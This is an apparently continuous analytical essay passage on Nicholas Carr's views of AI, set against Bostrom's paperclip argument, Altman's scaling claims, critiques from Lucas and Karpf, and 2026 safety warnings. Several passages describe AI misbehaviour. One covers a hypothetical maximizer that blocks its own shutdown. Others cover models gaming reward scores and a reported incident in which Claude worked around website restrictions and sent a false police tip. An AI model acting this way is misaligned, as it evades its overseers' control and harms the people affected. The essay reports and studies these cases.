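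Other AI companies have published similar work. OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) reports that 98% of the scientists who answered its survey expect AI to speed up discovery in their field. The study covers scientists enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for academic researchers, so they had already chosen the product. Anthropic's economics team analysed 207,000 research sessions for *How scientists use Claude* (2026). Outsiders can't simply repeat this kind of research, because the companies that sell the models also hold the best data on how people use them.

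Some evidence comes from outside the companies that sell AI. In *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults for Northeastern University. A third of workers said that AI saved them at least an hour a week. Just 9% said it saved them eight hours or more, but this group accounted for over half of all the hours saved. So some people report large savings to university researchers too, and Google's average of nearly seven hours may also hide big differences between scientists. The university has no product to sell, so it lacks a seller's motive to overstate the savings, but its figures still rest on workers' own estimates.

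Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025) refers to a study by Aidan Toner-Rodgers of MIT. According to the editor's note on the article, MIT later said it had "no confidence" in the study's data.

Time saved is also a poor measure of whether science gets better, which is what people want to know. Issues in Science and Technology's *Charting a Course for AI in Science* cites a 2025 survey in which 58% of researchers worldwide used AI tools, but only 22% of the American respondents thought the tools would improve the quality of their work. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists’ Impact but Contract Science’s Focus*, conclude that AI helps individual scientists but narrows what science as a whole studies. Even this study isn't fully independent, because co-author James Evans also leads a team at Google, according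 to sciencenews.dk's *Using AI gives researchers a career boost*.

The most useful addition would be an experiment run by researchers with no stake in the result. They could give AI tools to some laboratories, chosen at random, and make the others wait, then compare how many experiments each group finished and how many of the findings held up. This would address the faulty estimates, the self-selected users and the conflict of interest. Carr's suspicion is a good reason to ask for such an experiment, but we can't use it to predict the result.

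Carr is less certain about the outcome than his posts suggest. In an interview with Akash Kapur (2025), in *How Technologies Divide Us*, he compared AI with the internet of the late 1990s, when there was also great excitement and enormous financial speculation. He said the stories people told about the internet at the time turned out to be wrong, but its "true revolutionary power" became clear a few years after the crash. So he accepts that people can badly oversell a technology that does change the world.

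### Lucas's criticism

Some critics on the left think Carr's account of the industry doesn't go far enough. Rob Lucas surveyed Carr's books up to *The Shallows* in *The Critical Net Critic*, a 2012 essay in the socialist journal New Left Review. He admired their clarity and historical range, and found Carr's economic history far more realistic than the "gush" of *Wired* magazine. He also credited Carr with noticing, in *The Big Switch*, that computers were putting people out of work while the few who controlled the data centres grew extremely rich.

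Lucas thought Carr lost sight of this in *The Shallows*. The book's main argument involves only a person and the device they are using. Lucas called this the "standpoint of the user-interface designer", because designers use the same kind of research to improve their websites. From that standpoint, the natural remedy for distraction is a less distracting gadget. But a better gadget won't help with other reasons people struggle to read long books, such as insecure jobs and work that follows them home.

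Lucas made a similar point about history. A commercial trade in manuscripts had been growing since the end of the twelfth century, so Gutenberg's press met a demand for books that already existed. He also thought that Carr's 2003 distinction between proprietary and infrastructural technology hid the question of ownership. Google's data centres were part of the internet's infrastructure, yet Google owned them, kept their technology secret, and had little to fear from would-be competitors. The same is true of the leading AI models, which very few companies can build even though anyone can use them.

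The complaint continued after *The Shallows*. Reviewing *The Glass Cage* in The Baffler, Evgeny Morozov asked why American technology critics were so hesitant about politics, since a critic's opposition to Silicon Valley doesn't show what the critic supports.

Carr has since answered much of this criticism. In a 2019 essay for the Los Angeles Review of Books on how Google and Facebook "corrupted capitalism", he praised Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*. The essay's title suggests where he and Lucas still differ, since Lucas sees the web as a product of capitalism and would be unlikely to say that two companies had corrupted capitalism. In The New Atlantis in 2021, Carr called for new media legislation modeled on how American democracy regulated new media a century ago. He told Kapur that part of the trouble began when the United States abandoned its controls on the media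 and communications industries at the end of the last century. *Operation Gaslight* (Carr, 2026) follows Jacob Siegel's history of how American governments since 1917 have used communication systems to steer public opinion. Carr's post about Spotify discusses the company's costs and who gets paid, which Lucas found missing from *The Shallows*.

Carr is much vaguer about what people should do about it. He told Kapur that "some things should not be industrialized" and that the outcome depends on "the choices we make — or allow others to make on our behalf". In *Episode 2*, a podcast interview with Mark Oppenheimer, he said that if people communicate too much, the obvious solution is "to not communicate so much". This is advice for individual phone users, which is also what Lucas found Carr offering in 2012.

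"We're the machine's makers before we're its victims," Carr writes in "Botched Little Animals", and in "The Erasive Age" he calls people who rely on AI complicit in erasing culture. It is fair to remind users that they like these products, but Carr's "we" can easily obscure who made the decisions behind them. A student who asks a chatbot for an essay plan didn't decide what to train it on or whether to pay the writers.

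## Where does Carr stand between those who want AI sped up and those who fear it?

Carr has always worried more about the people who build machines than about the machines themselves. This separates him both from accelerationists, who trust the builders, and from people who fear that an AI system could escape its builders' control. He showed little interest in that fear in 2014, and he has since reinterpreted it without quite accepting it.

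### The 2014 post and the reply to it

In October 2014 Elon Musk told an audience at MIT that AI was "our biggest existential threat" and compared work on it to "summoning the demon". According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?*, he also wanted governments to start regulating it. Carr wrote on his blog that year that such talk left him "yawning". In a passage that The New Atlantis reproduced, he called the odds "exquisitely small" that computers would become thoughtful enough to want to take over the world, hatch a "nefarious plan" and carry it out, though he allowed that it was possible. He thought anyone looking for an existential threat would do better to worry about flood, famine, plague and war.

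Charles Rubin, a political scientist, replied to Carr in The New Atlantis. He had just published *Eclipse of Man*, a book about people who look forward to replacing humanity with something better. Rubin didn't dispute the odds, but he asked why Carr had limited his scepticism to "the near future", when work done now might make something possible much later. He also pointed out that nobody is in favour of famine, whereas some people are trying to build conscious machines and find the end of humanity appealing.

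Carr answered in the comments that he would gladly extend his scepticism to the far future, since he had mentioned the near future only because the "prophets of the AI apocalypse" had set that timetable. He agreed that the people Rubin described were worrying, but he worried about their misanthropy rather than their chances of success. His 2026 post on Promethean shame suggests that he still does. In an excerpt in Desperado Philosophy's *Promethean Shame*, Carr writes that manufactured products now seem to mock people as "outdated masses of meat and bone".

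Both men were discussing whether a machine could become conscious and want things. The best-known argument for existential risk from AI doesn't depend on that.

### What the paperclip argument needs

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* also came out in 2014, asks people to imagine an AI system that is much better than people at planning and whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Almost any plan for making more paperclips works better with more metal, energy and money, so the system acquires them. It also prevents anyone from switching it off, because that would mean fewer paperclips. Eventually it turns everything within reach into paperclips, including people, whose bodies contain atoms it can use.

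Bostrom's machine needs only a badly chosen goal and enough ability to pursue it. It doesn't hate anyone, and it needn't be conscious or thoughtful in any sense that Carr would recognise. Carr's 2014 estimate therefore covers the wrong event. He multiplied together the chances that a machine would develop ambition, form a wicked plan and succeed, but Bostrom's argument requires neither ambition nor wickedness. Carr's doubts about whether machines understand anything don't do much to answer Bostrom either, because a system that understood nothing could still be very good at pursuing its goal.

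Bostrom argues that a machine could be clever enough to realise that nobody wanted the world turned into paperclips and still turn it into paperclips. Knowing what people want doesn't give a machine any reason to do it, just as a con man can understand his victim very well without wanting to help him.

Sceptics do better to question whether such a capable system will exist and whether anyone will be able to stop it. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) divides the case for catastrophe into a three-link chain: an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself; superintelligence; and lethal misalignment, in which the resulting system has goals that kill people. It compares each link with the evidence from 2023 to 2025. This scepticism is more relevant than Carr's, but the behaviour of weaker systems is limited evidence about stronger ones, and the evidence ends before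 the events of 2026.

### "Is AI the Paperclip?"

In a February 2026 post called "Is AI the Paperclip?", Carr says he has left the sceptics' camp. He does not retract what he wrote in 2014, but he has changed what Bostrom's paperclip story is about. In the passage reproduced in Nielsen's note *Is AI the Paperclip?*, Carr argues that the story becomes compelling as a fable rather than a thought experiment, with people as the maximizer and AI as the paperclip: "It's not really about AIs making paperclips. It's about people making AIs." People, he writes, are "madly harvesting the world's resources" to make AI as good as it can be.

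Carr's main example is Musk, who had given up his earlier misgivings. The week before, Musk had announced that he was merging his AI company, xAI, into his rocket company, SpaceX, to build "a sentient sun", and had said that AI could grow in the long term only by moving into space. Carr calls this "exactly what Bostrom predicted" and says the monomaniacs won't stop at the Earth's resources.

Bostrom's argument was about what a machine might do after people had lost control of it, so he didn't predict this. Someone can fully accept Carr's fable and still think the odds of a machine takeover are extremely small. But for someone who also accepts Bostrom's thought experiment, the fable gives more reason to worry, because people who can't stop building AI are unlikely to stop in time if it becomes dangerous.

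The science-fiction writer Charles Stross applied the paperclip-maximizer story to people before Carr did. According to Mishra's *Corporations as Paperclip Maximizers* (2025), Stross argues that corporations are paperclip maximizers because they pursue profit whatever else it damages. Stross's version better explains why the pursuit continues, since a company that neglects profit loses its investors and its managers may lose their jobs. Carr's "we" includes everyone from Musk to people who have never used a chatbot, and most of them have many goals besides better AI.

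His claim that the monomaniacs will not stop also seems to conflict with his own history of technology. In 2003 he described how investors built far too many railways before prices collapsed and construction slowed. The AI companies might also run short of willing lenders, which Bostrom's machine never would.

### The price of the next step

Carr's post also contains an economic argument. It concerns a claim by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. In base 10, going from 10 units of resources to 100 raises the logarithm from 1 to 2, and raising it to 3 takes 1,000 units. If each rise counts as one step of performance, every step takes ten times the resources of the one before. Steady progress would then require exponentially growing amounts of chips, electricity and money.

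This seems to clash with an estimate that the research group Epoch AI published in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. In one example, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. At the average rate, it would have fallen about 47-fold in 18 months.

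Both claims can be true because Altman's logarithm gives the price of a better result at one moment, while Epoch tracks the price of the same result over time. Suppose that one level of performance costs $1 billion today and the next level costs $10 billion. If all costs fell 13-fold in a year, the higher level would then cost about $770 million. A company that never raised its budget would still climb slightly more than one level a year, but it won't want to wait if its rivals are prepared to pay $10 billion now.

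The example is too favorable to the industry in one respect, because Epoch measured the cost of getting answers from models, and the cost of building a new leading model may not fall as fast. Some of the savings probably also depend on companies that spend heavily, since developers can train small, cheap models on the output of large, expensive ones. If companies stopped building the large models, the small ones might not keep improving as fast.

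Altman made his claim about logarithms in a February 2025 blog post, *Three Observations*. Carr leaves out the other two observations. One is that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, which is close to Epoch's later figure. The other is that the social and economic value of each equal gain in intelligence grows "super-exponentially", so Altman saw no reason for investment to stop growing exponentially soon.

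The omission about cost weakens Carr's argument less than one might expect, because he is complaining about the industry's total consumption. Altman adds that lower prices lead to much more use, and if use grows faster than the cost of each answer falls, total consumption still rises.

Leaving out value matters more. Bostrom chose paperclips because nobody has any use for a planet's worth of them. If each step in AI costs ten times as much as the last but is worth twenty times as much, paying for it is a sensible investment, unlike the maximizer's behaviour. The fable fits AI only if more AI isn't worth what it consumes, and Carr and Altman disagree about that. Altman doesn't prove his side either. He gives no way to measure the value he has in mind, and he runs a company that constantly needs investors. Even a large total wouldn't show who gets the benefits and who puts up with the data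 centres.

### Doing what we ask

Carr had come much closer to the safety researchers' argument a year earlier, apparently without meaning to. "Strong Men and Strong Machines", published in March 2025, draws on Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Carr quotes Wiener's warning that machines will carry out the requests we actually make, "not what we ought to ask them to do", a sentence that Nielsen (2025) picked out in *Strong Men and Strong Machines*.

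This is Bostrom's paperclip argument, made more than fifty years earlier. Wiener assumed that the machine would be obedient, not thoughtful or malicious, and that people would be careless about what they requested. In 1960 he warned that people who can't interfere with a machine once it has started had better be sure its purpose is the one they want. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, often quotes that warning.

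In the other passage Carr takes from Wiener, Wiener criticizes the character of an engineer who loved his player-piano but didn't care about the music. Wiener thought this attitude was fine in a schoolboy but much less so in someone responsible for a country's cultural future. If character is the problem, the remedy is wiser people asking for better things. Safety researchers agree that people can ask for the wrong thing, but they also worry that an AI system may not reliably do what it is asked, which better character wouldn't fix. Engineers don't write a goal into a modern AI system the way Wiener's contemporaries might have expected to. They train it by rewarding some outputs over others, and it may learn to pursue something other than what they meant to reward.

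### A harm that needs no takeover

Carr's best example of people asking for the wrong thing comes from schools. In "The Myth of Automated Learning" (2025, excerpted in Nielsen 2025), he argues that AI threatens education less by encouraging cheating than by discouraging learning. A teacher sets an essay so that students will read sources critically, put ideas together, form a thesis and express it clearly. The student can throw the essay away once the teacher has graded it, but a student who gets the essay from a chatbot misses the learning it was meant to produce.

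Nielsen's longer excerpt includes Carr's summary that "a B student can produce A work while turning into a C student". In *The Glass Cage*, he had written about workers who lose skills by leaving them to machines. A student who has never written an essay unaided has no skill to lose and may not notice the lack. Carr raised similar concerns about writing and thought in an interview, *Writing, Friction, and Ghoulish AI* (Leake, 2025).

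A chatbot can cause this harm without understanding the essay or wanting anything, as long as it writes well. If it produced C work, the B student would have a good reason to keep writing. Carr's argument about schools therefore gets stronger as the models improve, unlike his argument that machines lack most of what makes a mind.

The evidence in the excerpts is thin. One student admits to being unable to go ten seconds without the chatbot while doing assignments, and to "learning NOTHING". Carr would defend relying on this account. When Pullen asked him in 2026 to name a journalistic rule he hates, he chose the one against anecdotes, because he thinks we can learn a lot more by talking to people about how they use a tool. The student's account shows how the harm can happen and what it feels like, but not how many students are in the same position or whether a chatbot that asked questions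 instead of supplying answers would help them.

The teacher's problem also closely resembles one that worries AI safety researchers. The teacher wants the student to learn but can grade only the paper, so the student finds a way to produce the paper without learning. Similarly, a company that trains an AI system wants it to be helpful but can score only its outputs, so the system may find ways to score well without helping.

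### Between the camps

In late 2024 the technology journalist Casey Newton divided opinion about AI into two camps, "AI is fake and sucks" and "AI is real and dangerous", and broadly sided with the second. Karpf objected, in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, that most sceptics he knew, himself included, thought AI was real, and dangerous specifically because it doesn't work as advertised. His slogan was "AI is real, but the hype is manufactured."

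Karpf distinguishes two ways for a technology to go wrong. It can work as intended, but on such a scale that the results surprise everyone. Or institutions can come to rely on it despite its remaining flaws, as American police departments did with ShotSpotter, a gunfire-locating system whose error rates never got low enough to be useful. Newton's labels obscure this difference because they combine whether a technology works and whether it is dangerous into a single question.

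Carr fits neither of Newton's camps. When he writes that the industry has shrunk the meaning of intelligence to suit its machines, he sounds like a member of the first. But his arguments about students and novelists belong in the second, "real and dangerous", since a machine that couldn't write would do neither group much harm. He fears that people will hand over things they ought to keep doing themselves, which isn't what most people in the second camp worry about. Karpf's slogan suits him better than either label, although Karpf wrote when OpenAI's GPT-5 was late and he could count the delay as evidence for the sceptics, which nobody could do after the mathematics of 2026.

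Carr differs more clearly from the accelerationists. He told Oppenheimer that modern society has come to see technology as "a kind of religion", and that people put their faith in it and expect a better world in return. In "Flame and Filament", a passage Nielsen quotes, Carr explains why this faith persists. He writes that "progress covers its tracks" because the older people who remember what a new technology replaced eventually die, and only the sense of what it brought remains.

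That is a shrewd point about memory, but people also forget the miseries that technology ended. Hardly anyone in a rich country remembers losing a child to diphtheria. Accelerationists emphasize this. In his 2023 manifesto, whose tone Carr found repugnant, Marc Andreessen argues that slowing AI down will cause deaths that AI would have prevented. Calling this a religion doesn't answer the argument. Carr would need to say which benefits he would delay, and for how long, to protect the things he values.

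Another argument for speeding up AI depends on rivalry with China. Feeney (2025), reviewing a book by Alex Karp, the chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, complains that Karp insists America must master AI first but never describes what losing would involve. Feeney also names Carr among those who suggested that DOGE, Musk's cost-cutting operation inside the US government, was gathering official data for an AI system of Musk's. The Trump administration denied it. Whether or not the suspicion was justified, it is typical of Carr because it concerns what a powerful man might do with AI, not what AI might do by itself.

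### The warnings of autumn 2026

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published in October 2026, describes actions its model Claude took on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. In July, one version, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, and the police heard about it two months later, a delay they called "unacceptable". Anthropic described the effects as minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

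This can be troubling even if Claude had no nefarious plan. A system that gets around an obstacle to finish its task is doing, on a very small scale, what Bostrom described. But the scale matters. A false tip in a spam folder is evidence that companies can't fully control what their models do, and very weak evidence that a model could defeat everyone who tried to stop it.

Some people who know the technology well think an AI takeover could happen soon. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to Forbes Australia, his reason was that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and models are learning to game the scoring.

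Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed laws that would require outside testing, let the government block risky training, and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. He opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic would be writing the rules to suit itself. Carr has a similar suspicion, and both are reasons to check Amodei's claims against other evidence, such as the incidents his company disclosed.

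Carr doesn't appear to have commented publicly on the incidents, Christiano's forecast or Amodei's proposals. His interview with Pullen took place a few months earlier and dealt with attention, politics and AI summaries. It would be a mistake to infer his opinion from a blog post he wrote in 2014, when no chatbot could have filled in a police form, or from a fable about people.

Carr could reject the idea of superintelligence and still take the warnings about AI seriously. The computer scientist Cal Newport, who wrote *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, also rejects the idea but still wants someone to intervene. He thinks a small group of companies has become too attached to it to behave reasonably, and that AI research could continue with much less damage if they pursued it differently. His view is quite close to Carr's in "Is AI the Paperclip?", except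 that Newport says whom he wants to restrain. Carr told Oppenheimer that some regulation of social media would help, but he relied mainly on personal choice. Personal choice can't protect people from a badly controlled AI system, because they can't opt out of its effects the way they can give up a smartphone.
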